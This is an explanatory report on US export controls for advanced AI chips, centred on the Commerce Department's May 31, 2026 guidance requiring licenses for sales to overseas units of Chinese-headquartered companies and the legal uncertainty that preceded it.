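# The May 2026 US guidance on AI chip sales to Chinese companies' overseas units

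## How do US export controls on AI chips work?

On Sunday, May 31, 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a short notice, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It told exporters that they need a license to sell advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever the buyer is located. BIS called this a clarification of a requirement from November 2023, but critics and some officials said the government had allowed such sales without a license for the past year.

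### The bureau, the license and the reach of US law

BIS writes and enforces the US controls on goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, Commerce alone investigates violations under that law, both criminal and civil, and enforces it. Congress also exempted these rules from the usual requirement to publish a draft and collect comments first, so BIS can change them quickly. For example, its January 2026 rule on chips for China took effect the day it was published.

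A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, with named goods and a named recipient. Most American goods are exported without one. Where the EAR require a license, the seller applies, BIS consults other agencies, and a published review policy indicates the likely outcome. Under "case-by-case review", the agencies weigh the facts of the sale. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which are standing permissions for sellers who meet set conditions. A sale that requires a license can still be approved, though for the best chips and Chinese buyers the requirement is nearly a ban.

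Many AI chips subject to US export controls never pass through an American port. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is based in California, but the contract manufacturer TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan. Another Asian firm may build them into servers, and a dealer in Singapore may sell the servers to a data center in Malaysia. An American regulator has authority over that last sale because of how the EAR define transactions and products.

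Besides exports from the United States, the EAR cover reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within one foreign country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the license requirement for AI chips applies to all three. A Malaysian data center can therefore need a US license to transfer its servers to another company in Malaysia.

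US export controls can cover a chip made in Taiwan because of how it was made. Goods of US origin stay under the EAR wherever they go. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item also falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes out of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Every leading chip factory depends on American machines and design software, so practically every leading AI chip qualifies. The version of the rule for AI chips applies worldwide. BIS kept that reach when it rewrote much of the chip regime in November 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as a major development in its own right.

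### How a chip comes under control

The EAR include a long list of goods, the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a classification number. In 3A090, the entry for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment and components; a D or an E in place of the A would mark software or technology. Entries that begin with 4 cover computers, and those that begin with 5 cover telecommunications and information security. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the older criteria in 3A090 with two simpler paragraphs, 3A090.a for the most powerful chips and 3A090.b for a band below them. A later paragraph, 3A090.c, covers the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.

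Neither of the two processor paragraphs contains a brand name. Whether a chip falls under them depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, a step that neural networks repeat many times. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so datasheet figures normally include the doubling already. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Most AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score for each number format. Where the scores differ, the highest one counts, so a maker cannot lower a chip's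 score by quoting a different format. Datasheets often list a doubled speed that relies on "sparsity", a shortcut for skipping zeros, but the regulations use the "dense" figure, which excludes it.

Paragraph a covers every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. Paragraph b covers two groups of less powerful chips: those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The density test is meant to stop designers from splitting one large chip into several smaller ones that each fall under the TPP limit, then connecting them. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt from paragraph b, and also from paragraph a if their TPP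 is below 4,800.

Nvidia's B200, a standard data-center chip of its Blackwell generation, far exceeds these thresholds. Nvidia's specifications give it about 4,500 trillion dense operations per second on eight-bit numbers. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 36,000, seven and a half times the threshold of paragraph a. The four-bit figure, about 9,000 trillion, gives the same TPP when multiplied by 4. The H200, from the older Hopper generation, performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368, almost certainly on purpose to stay just under the 2,400 threshold.

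Customers usually buy these chips in circuit boards, servers or whole racks. If the list named only the chip, a dealer could mount it on a board and sell the board under a less restricted classification. Entry 4A090 therefore covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain a 3A090 chip. A server may also match a different entry, often 5A002, which covers encryption. Until October 2023, the regulations had a catch-all for any other listed item that reached the same performance. BIS then replaced it with ".z" paragraphs in nine named entries, including 5A002. A server's classification depends on the chip inside, so a server with a 3A090.a chip is classified as 4A090.a or, for instance, 5A002.z.1.a, and carries the same restrictions as the chip. The regulations call the chips and the machines that contain them "advanced computing items". Exporters were still unsure about this in June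 2026, so BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the May 31 notice applied to the servers too.

### Destination, end user and end use

Whether a sale needs a license can depend on the item's destination, recipient and intended use, as well as its classification. Part 742 of the EAR contains the controls based on classification, most of which are tied to destinations. Part 744 contains the controls on end users and end uses.

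Under a control by destination, whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item's classification and the country it is going to. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules always name it separately. The text in force in June 2026, in eCFR's *Regional stability*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, required a license for paragraph b items going to countries in D:5, D:1 (national-security concern) or D:4 (missile-technology concern), except those that also appear in two groups of partner countries.

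For paragraph a items, which include every chip in the Blackwell class, the same section required a license for every destination. This requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but the requirement was still in the printed regulations in spring 2026.

An end-user control depends on who the recipient is. The best-known example is the Entity List, which names specific companies. BIS can also control a whole class of recipients, as in the 2023 headquarters rule, which covers companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

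End-use controls restrict sales for particular purposes, such as nuclear weapons, missiles or military intelligence. Many of them apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden purpose. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this includes "an awareness of a high probability", so ignoring obvious warning signs does not exempt a seller. A plain destination control requires a license regardless of what the seller knew.

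Suppose a dealer has three orders for Blackwell servers, all for delivery to Malaysia. One comes from a Malaysian bank, one from the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company, and one from a Malaysian data center that plans to rent the servers to Chinese customers over a network. A control on shipments to China would cover none of these orders. A control on Chinese end users would cover the subsidiary's order but not the data center's, because the data center is not Chinese. A control on end use could cover the data center's order, but BIS had none for that purpose until the November 2026 rule. A control on Malaysia as a destination would cover all three orders, including the bank's.

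These controls overlap, so a sale that needs no license under one control may still need one under another. The headquarters rule is about the buyer, but by 2025 its text for the strongest chips was in part 742, within the worldwide requirement that BIS had stopped enforcing. Most of the argument over the May 31 notice stems from that placement.

### What China itself could buy in spring 2026

From 2022 until the end of 2025, BIS reviewed applications to ship high-end AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, and its competitor AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government. BIS put this into effect on January 15, 2026.

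BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such chips to case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between processor and memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS fitted the limits closely to the two products; the MI325X, for example, has a TPP of roughly 20,900. The B200, with a TPP of 36,000, and the data-center chips of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, are far outside the limits and remained under the presumption of denial.

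The new policy attached conditions to sales. The chip must already have been on the US market when the rule was published. The exporter must certify that filling the Chinese order will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. Exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. BIS states this limit in shipments in its introduction to the rule and in total TPP in the regulation itself, but for a single model the two should be about the same.

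The Chinese customer also cannot be a military or intelligence user and must have procedures to prevent such users from accessing the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located, or have parent companies, in China, Russia and six other places. Morgan Lewis considers this a marked departure from the bureau's earlier position that remote access alone is not an export. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States.

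Requiring the chips to pass through a laboratory in the United States also lets the government collect revenue on them, because they incur the 25 percent import tariff that Trump proclaimed on January 14. They would avoid the tariff if they went straight from Taiwan to China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) says the tariff covers two narrow performance bands, a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and one of 20,800 to 21,100, each with its own range of memory bandwidth. The H200 falls in the first band and the MI325X in the second. Chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses are exempt.

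Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the change by arguing that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry. Tang and Tran (2026) questioned the policy in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. They cite an estimate that it would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own factories were likely to make that year. They also doubt that anyone can audit the conditions once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect them and shell companies can hide who uses them. That objection seems hard to answer, since most of the safeguards are promises that the exporter collects before shipment.

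The H200 policy appears to still be in force as of December 2026. The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amended the same section of the EAR, but BIS did not list the H200 policy among the rule's changes.

The January rule did not loosen controls on sales to Chinese companies' units abroad. Case-by-case review is open only to exports from the United States to end users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports from third countries, and for sales to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau. An application to export H200s to a company in Shanghai could thus be approved, while an application to sell the same chip to its Singapore subsidiary would probably be refused. The presumption of denial matters only if the seller needs a license, however, and it had become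 disputed whether sales to such subsidiaries required one.

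## How did the rule on Chinese companies abroad come into doubt?

In January 2025, BIS moved part of the headquarters rule into its worldwide license requirement. When it stopped enforcing that requirement in May 2025, it did not explain what that meant for the headquarters rule.

### The 2023 control on buyers

The first US controls on AI chips, from October 2022, applied to shipments to China and Macau. A Chinese company could still buy the chips for a data center in another country and train its models there. In its October 2023 rule, BIS identified this as the problem to solve, saying that companies from China and other embargoed countries could set up servers abroad and keep training AI models in ways that harmed US national security.

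The headquarters rule took effect on November 17, 2023, as § 744.23(a)(3)(i) of the EAR. It required a license for any advanced computing item if the seller had "knowledge" that the item was going to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. It applied to both paragraph a and paragraph b chips. BIS's example of a target was a Chinese cloud provider operating outside China. The rule did not exempt friendly countries, so a seller needed a license to supply a Beijing company's subsidiary in Germany or Japan, just as in Malaysia.

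In the same document as the headquarters rule, BIS extended the license requirement, which already covered shipments to China and Macau, to about 45 countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia, because it feared that dealers there would send chips on to China. Local buyers in the listed countries that were not under embargo could expect approval, while Chinese companies' units there faced a presumption of denial. In countries not on the list, such as Malaysia, local buyers needed no license, but the headquarters rule required one for sales to Chinese companies' units. Together, the two provisions covered Chinese companies' units everywhere outside the United States.

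BIS also had to widen the foreign direct product rule to match. Until then, the version for AI chips had applied only to chips going to China or Macau. BIS extended it to the longer list of countries, and to the whole world when the product was for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. According to a note, this applied whether the company was the purchaser, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the rule by having a Malaysian distributor place the order.

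The word "knowledge" limited the control, so a seller who checked the buyer and had no reason to suspect a Chinese parent did not violate it. The meaning of "headquarters" was less clear. BIS put the rule into effect while it was still asking the public how to define the term and whether sellers could get the information they needed to apply it. In the same document, BIS asked for ideas on the related problem of Chinese customers renting computing power from cloud companies, which the headquarters rule did not address.

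BIS left sellers few ways to avoid the license requirement. It created a license exception that Chinese companies' foreign units could use for less powerful chips, but data-center chips in paragraph a did not qualify. In April 2024, BIS issued corrections that also added companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau to the section that restricts license exceptions generally. By then, the rule on Chinese companies abroad was fairly complete and explicit about which buyers it covered.

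### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, BIS replaced much of this structure with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. While the earlier rules were meant mainly to keep chips from China, this one was meant to control the worldwide spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips.

The new rule sorted countries into three groups, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under arms embargoes remained cut off. Most countries were in between. A company there could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a license (the H100 is a slightly older relative of the H200), but each country had a total limit of 50,000 for 2025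 to 2027. A country could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies could exceed the limits if they met strict security and reporting standards.

BIS built this system by first requiring a license for everyone and then writing exceptions. The worldwide requirement for paragraph a chips is in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) of the February 2025 eCFR text.

Once every foreign buyer of these chips needed a license or an exception, a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was redundant, so BIS removed the paragraph a chips from § 744.23(a)(3). It kept the headquarters test for the weaker paragraph b chips because it had not imposed a worldwide requirement on them. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, the text of § 744.23 as amended, requires a license for paragraph b chips and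 the high-bandwidth memory in paragraph c when they go to a Chinese company's unit abroad, but no longer lists the paragraph a chips.

The move made no practical difference as long as BIS enforced the worldwide requirement. A sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license before the change and would still need one after it. Unlike the earlier wording, though, the new paragraph does not mention headquarters or parent companies, because it applies to every buyer. It also has no "knowledge" condition, because it is a control on destinations. BIS still considered the buyer's parent when deciding whether to grant a license, but the parent no longer affected whether the seller needed one.

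BIS did the same with the older list of about 45 countries, keeping it as a separate requirement for paragraph b chips, in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(B), but replacing it with the worldwide requirement for paragraph a chips. So from January 2025, even the ban on shipping the strongest chips directly to China depended on the paragraph that required a license worldwide.

The rule also took effect before sellers had to comply with it. The text of the regulations changed on January 13, 2025, but BIS did not require compliance until May 15, 2025, or until January 15, 2026 for a few paragraphs on data-center security. Goods already on their way on May 15 could still arrive under the old terms until June 16. BIS said companies needed time to study the rule and comment on it. From January 13, the text of § 744.23 no longer covered paragraph a chips. But since that narrowing was itself one of the changes,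 the sensible reading is that the old headquarters rule went on applying to those chips until mid-May.

### What BIS announced on May 13, 2025

Two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), reports that BIS's head, Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS also promised to publish a regulation formally rescinding the rule and to issue a replacement later, but gave no timetable for either.

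BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule would have burdened American companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Kessler added that the administration would share American AI with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries". None of this suggests that BIS meant to let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips in Malaysia. But BIS did not mention the headquarters rule or distinguish the new parts of the AI Diffusion Rule from those carried over from 2023.

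The distinction mattered because a press release cannot move text from one section of the regulations to another. If BIS had published a rescission that day, it could have put the paragraph a chips back into § 744.23 and restored the old country list. Instead, the January text stayed in the regulations, with an instruction not to enforce it. For the strongest chips, that text was the only one that required a license for Chinese companies abroad.

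Taken literally, the instruction would even have freed direct sales of Blackwell chips to China, which also depended on the worldwide requirement. No one seems to have read it that way. Five days before the announcement, the Carnegie Endowment had reported that the administration appeared to be planning a full repeal that would keep the controls on arms-embargoed countries and on the Middle Eastern and Central Asian countries added in 2023. Exporters took the announcement to mean roughly that, and BIS continued to require licenses for China. So everyone agreed that some of the old system had survived, although BIS had not announced which parts. The roughly 45 listed countries were still covered, but readers had to infer whether Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere were covered too.

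Law firms quickly had to infer which rules now applied. Baker McKenzie concluded in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that the announcement "appears to restore" the regulations to their state before the AI Diffusion Rule. If so, paragraph a chips again needed a license for the listed countries and, under § 744.23(a)(3), for any company in the world with a headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS took the same position a year later, but Baker McKenzie had placed the requirement in § 744.23, whose text no longer covered these chips. The firm noted that the regulations had not changed and called its conclusion only "likely".

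The announcement could also be read more broadly. An update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* described it as covering both the rule and its "export license and compliance requirements". Taken literally, that includes the license requirement for paragraph a chips, whoever the buyer is. The update summarized the announcement for clients and gave no opinion on Chinese subsidiaries, but a company that wanted to sell to them could have found support in such a summary.

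BIS published three other documents on the same day, including one on a closely related subject. According to the law firm Reed Smith, BIS warned in this policy statement that a seller may need a license for chips used to train AI models if the seller knows the models are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another D:5 country. Baker McKenzie lists the situations BIS had in mind, including sales to cloud providers that will train models for companies headquartered in those countries.

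The policy statement did not settle whether the headquarters rule still applied. It was about what the chips are for, while the rule had applied to a Chinese company's data center abroad regardless of its purpose. One lawyer could take the statement as evidence that BIS was still worried about Chinese companies using chips outside China, while another could ask why BIS had discussed only weapons and military intelligence if it believed that all sales of these chips to Chinese-owned data centers still needed a license. The other two documents, on Huawei's AI chips and on the warning signs of smuggling, did not settle the question either.

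### The replacement that did not come

The uncertainty would not have mattered much if BIS had soon published its new rule. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment expected the administration to add controls on some Southeast Asian countries where smuggling had become common, including Malaysia and Thailand. A license requirement for Malaysia would have applied to every buyer there, including Chinese subsidiaries.

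Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported that by late July officials were debating whether to issue any replacement. Its two industry sources said the White House and the Commerce Department had not made a final decision. The administration was then negotiating with China on trade and had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 there. Semafor suggested that dropping the replacement would give Trump more flexibility in those talks, and that advisers close to the technology industry had gained influence relative to those who favored a harder line toward China.

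BIS kept drafting nonetheless. In March 2026, Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* reported that a 129-page draft, the sixth version, had left the Commerce Department for the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that coordinates other agencies' reviews before a rule comes out. Sending it required Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature. The draft, which an industry source called "diffusion 2.0", would have required foreign buyers to get US licenses for AI chips.

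The resemblance was a problem. A senior White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls or his administration's policy of encouraging AI exports. Another official called it a very early set of ideas, although it was the sixth version and had already reached interagency review. BIS did not issue the draft.

It is unclear how the drafts would have treated Chinese companies abroad. A license requirement for all foreign buyers would have covered them and settled the question for future sales. Without one, the text of the worldwide requirement in the eCFR was the same in June 2026 as in February 2025. BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule only with the November 2026 rule.

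### One rack on three dates

Suppose a server maker sells a rack of 72 Blackwell chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company, for use in the subsidiary's own data center near Kuala Lumpur. The maker knows who owns the subsidiary. The rack falls under paragraph (a), and Malaysia is not on the list of about 45 countries.

In December 2023 the sale would have needed a license under § 744.23(a)(3)(i). (Nvidia did not announce its Blackwell chips until March 2024, but a server with the older H100 would have had the same status.) The item was on the list, the buyer's parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country, and the seller knew it. BIS would have reviewed an application under a presumption of denial, and the exception for weaker chips would not have covered a data-center rack. The rule was clear in this case. It was harder to apply when ownership was unclear, for instance when a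 chain of holding companies obscured where the ultimate parent had its headquarters. The maker would have needed no license to sell the same rack to a Malaysian bank.

As of June 2025, § 744.23(a)(3) did not mention the rack. The worldwide requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) did apply to it, but BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule that created that requirement, which left the lawyer with at least three defensible answers.

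A lawyer who followed Baker McKenzie would have told the maker to apply for a license. On this view, BIS had abandoned only the new parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, and the headquarters rule was not one of them. This reading fits the purpose of the announcement well, but it depends on treating a deleted provision as if it were still there.

A lawyer who put more weight on the wording could have concluded that BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for this sale. The headquarters rule for paragraph a chips was no longer in § 744.23, and the requirement that replaced it was part of the rule that officials had orders not to enforce. Yet the maker would clearly have needed a license to sell the subsidiary less powerful paragraph b chips, because § 744.23 still covered those. BIS probably did not want to treat the weaker chips more strictly, but the regulations and the press release, read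 together, allow that result.

A very cautious lawyer would have pointed out that the worldwide requirement was still law, and that BIS could later decide to enforce it. Strictly speaking, the maker needed a license even to sell to the Malaysian bank. Few exporters would have applied for one after BIS had publicly told its officials not to enforce the requirement, but selling without a license to a Chinese-owned buyer was much riskier. The maker could also have asked BIS for an advisory opinion, a written answer about how the regulations apply, before shipping.

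In June 2026 the text of both sections was the same as a year earlier, but BIS had now explained how it read them. In the May 31 notice, BIS said its non-enforcement policy had never covered buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. The maker therefore needed a license for the rack, and the lawyer could no longer assume that BIS would not enforce the rule against the sale. The license requirement came from § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), not from § 744.23, where the headquarters rule had started.

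The change of section makes the rule stricter than it was in 2023. Hogan Lovells points out that the controls in § 742.6 impose strict liability, so BIS could penalize a seller who did not know that the buyer had a Chinese parent. Suppose the Beijing company had hidden its ownership behind a Singapore holding company, and the server maker had made reasonable checks and found nothing. The sale would not have broken the headquarters rule in December 2023, but it could have been a violation in June 2026.

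That is hard to reconcile with BIS's argument that it was only continuing to enforce a requirement older than the AI Diffusion Rule. Unlike the requirement BIS was enforcing in 2026, the 2023 one depended on the seller's knowledge. The paragraph itself also did not limit the requirement to Chinese-owned and other D:5 or Macau buyers. BIS limited enforcement to those buyers as a matter of policy. Under the paragraph's text, the Malaysian bank still needed a license for the same rack, but BIS had chosen not to enforce that.

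## What did Commerce say on May 31, 2026?

### The "floodgates" paper

An unsigned paper dated May 29, 2026, "The floodgates have quietly opened", brought the doubt about Chinese companies' foreign units to public attention. Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin wrote that it had circulated in Washington before BIS acted. Hawkins reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, a Bloomberg story of June 5, that people outside the Trump administration wrote the paper. Neither story gives their names.

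The paper said that BIS's decisions of May 2025 had created two gaps: Chinese companies could buy the most advanced AI chips without a license in most countries outside China, and contract chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung could make advanced chips for them. The paper concluded that Chinese companies in effect no longer faced any US restrictions on getting the best AI chips. It also claimed that BIS had confirmed the first gap in a written opinion to one company, which BIS denies.

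That conclusion was too strong. Nvidia and AMD had their own license requirements for sales to Chinese customers anywhere, and as Hawkins notes, it was widely understood that BIS still enforced its controls on the roughly 45 countries listed in 2023. But other companies usually sell the chips built into servers, and the requirements on Nvidia and AMD did not cover those sales. If the legal argument behind that conclusion was right, a Chinese company could have avoided most of the remaining restrictions by ordering from a server maker for delivery to Malaysia.

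The paper came out when the non-enforcement policy was already being challenged on another ground. On May 12, GAO had decided that BIS's announcement of the policy counted as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so it could not formally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress and the head of GAO. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expect the decision to have little practical effect because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, but they say it added to the confusion.

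The paper spread quickly through the government and alarmed both the White House and Congress. BIS posted its notice on Sunday morning, two days after the date on the paper. It said in the notice that it had "recently" received questions, but did not mention the paper or the GAO decision. BIS rarely publishes at weekends, so the paper was very probably the reason for the hurry.

### Which buyers and which items

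The notice is about one page long. BIS first defined the buyers as any entity with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the entity itself is located.

BIS did not define "headquarters" or "ultimate parent company". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that exporters had been asking since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. BIS may have made this question harder to answer by using the singular in most of the notice and the plural, "ultimate parent companies", in one place. Suppose a Beijing company and a Japanese company each own half of a data center business in Singapore. The business needs a license to receive Blackwell servers if both count as ultimate parents, but if only one can count, the seller has to work out which one.

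The opening paragraph mentions only exports "to" these companies. Further down, BIS refers to items "for" them, which is broader and could include servers that a Malaysian distributor buys on a Chinese customer's behalf. Hogan Lovells reads the requirement as covering items "to or for" such a company. BIS also specified that the requirement applies to all destinations outside the United States. It therefore does not affect a Chinese company's data center in Virginia, because a sale within the United States is not an export.

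BIS listed both paragraph a and paragraph b chips in its account of the 2023 rule but answered the question only for the ".a" items. It did not need to answer it for the weaker paragraph b chips because the AI Diffusion Rule had left them in § 744.23, which still names Chinese-owned buyers.

### How BIS narrowed the non-enforcement policy

BIS said it had been asked whether it was still enforcing the November 2023 requirement for ".a" items going to these companies in places where other buyers had not needed a license before the AI Diffusion Rule. It replied, "The answer is yes."

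BIS cited § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the worldwide license requirement, as its legal basis. It reasoned that the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers predated the AI Diffusion Rule, which had only moved it from one section to another. BIS said the non-enforcement policy covered that rule's "new compliance requirements" and so did not apply to this one, which dated from 2023.

The word "new" matters because it made the Bureau of Industry and Security's description of the policy narrower than the one it had given a year earlier. When the bureau announced the same policy in May 2025, it reported Kessler's instruction without that limit.

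After the notice, the non-enforcement policy applied to paragraph a items only if they were not for a company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. This condition does not mention the destination, so on its own it does not settle whether a German carmaker needed a license to ship Blackwell servers to its own plant in Shanghai. No one seriously doubted that the carmaker did, and Baker McKenzie's summary adds that the policy covers only shipments to places outside D:5 and Macau.

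BIS was just as brief about local buyers in the other countries on the 2023 list. It described them as countries where chip sales had required a license before the AI Diffusion Rule, and apparently assumed they still did. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule has since restored the older country requirements in the text.

### The exceptions that remained

Exporters needed a license unless they qualified for one of the exceptions in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii). The December 2025 version, in BIS's *License Exceptions*, lists eight, most of them narrow, covering such things as equipment sent abroad temporarily for testing or repair, replacement parts, items for the US government's own use, and software updates. One applies only to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) going to companies from a group of close allies, so a Chinese buyer can't use it. The list doesn't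 include the allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year that the AI Diffusion Rule gave buyers in most countries. None of the eight appears to let a Chinese company's foreign unit buy a new cluster of Blackwell chips.

This section gives BIS some support. It restricts license exceptions for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, "wherever located", and BIS kept that wording when it moved the license requirement in January 2025. The drafters evidently expected such buyers to need licenses. But a limit on exceptions matters only if another provision requires a license, and whether one did was the point in dispute.

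### Chips already in data centers

BIS also said that the notice did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise comply with the EAR to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of advanced computing items they already had. The EAR also restrict dealings in unlawfully exported goods, so an operator could otherwise have been at risk just for keeping its servers running.

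The allowance covers chips an operator already holds but does not authorize new purchases. It lasts only "until further notice", and BIS did not say who counts as a bona fide operator.

BIS ended the notice by referring readers to its procedures for license applications and for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violations, usually hoping for a lower penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* says the reference to self-disclosure may indicate that BIS expected exporters to review their past sales. That would fit BIS's position that the license requirement had applied all along, and that anyone who had sold to a Chinese subsidiary without a license during the previous year had broken the rules.

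### No change to the regulations

In this guidance notice, BIS explained how it reads and enforces its rules without amending them. On June 8, 2026, the eCFR still listed May 26, before the notice, as the date of the latest amendment to Title 15 of the federal regulations, which contains the EAR. An exporter had to read the notice alongside § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) to learn which buyers BIS was enforcing that provision against.

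Guidance of this kind cannot create a license requirement that the regulations lack, but the paragraph already required a license for every foreign buyer. BIS had created doubt about whether it would enforce that requirement, and an agency can resolve such doubt with a notice. Because BIS could also reverse its position with another notice, the guidance was a less secure basis for a long-term business decision than an amended rule would have been.

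Trade lawyers mostly described the notice as BIS did. In the South China Morning Post article *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, Liu (2026) reports that lawyers and people in the industry saw it as more of a clarification than a new restriction, and expected it to have less effect than the political reaction suggested.

### Which chips, and the June FAQ

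BIS named no products in the notice. On May 31, the first Reuters story gave Nvidia's Rubin and Blackwell processors and AMD's MI350X as examples of the chips in question. The updated story by Freifeld and Potkin mentioned only Blackwell.

All of them are covered because their performance is far above the threshold in paragraph a. AMD's specifications give the MI350X about 4,600 trillion dense operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is at least 36,800, slightly above the Blackwell B200's. Rubin is faster than Blackwell. The requirement would apply to any company's chip that is fast enough and subject to the EAR.

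At first, it was less clear whether the notice covered every form in which these chips are sold. In its answer about enforcement, BIS mentioned only ".a" items. An exporter could wonder whether a server classified as 5A002.z.1.a, where the "a" comes last, was an ".a" item or part of a separate ".z" group that BIS had not addressed. If the second reading had been right, the notice would have covered a Blackwell chip in one server but not the same chip in another.

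BIS answered in a single-question FAQ dated June 17, 2026. It wrote that the guidance applies to 3A090.a chips and to all other advanced computing items that contain them, including 4A090.a and the related ".z" items. BIS noted that the second paragraph of the notice had already listed the ".z" items among the advanced computing items. The regulation supports this answer, since § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) lists 5A002.z.1.a and the similar entries by number. The FAQ added no new items, but it removed an argument that a server maker might have used.

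### The first public statements

The press disagreed about how long the supposed gap had lasted. Reuters called it a year old, which is about right, since roughly twelve and a half months passed between the announcement of May 13, 2025, and the notice of May 31, 2026. Some later accounts give a longer period. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), for example, refers to roughly 18 months following the May 2025 decision, but that period would have ended in November 2026, five months after the article appeared. The article also attributes to BIS a sentence that is not in the notice and comes almost word for word from the summary by Rosenbaum and Levitt.

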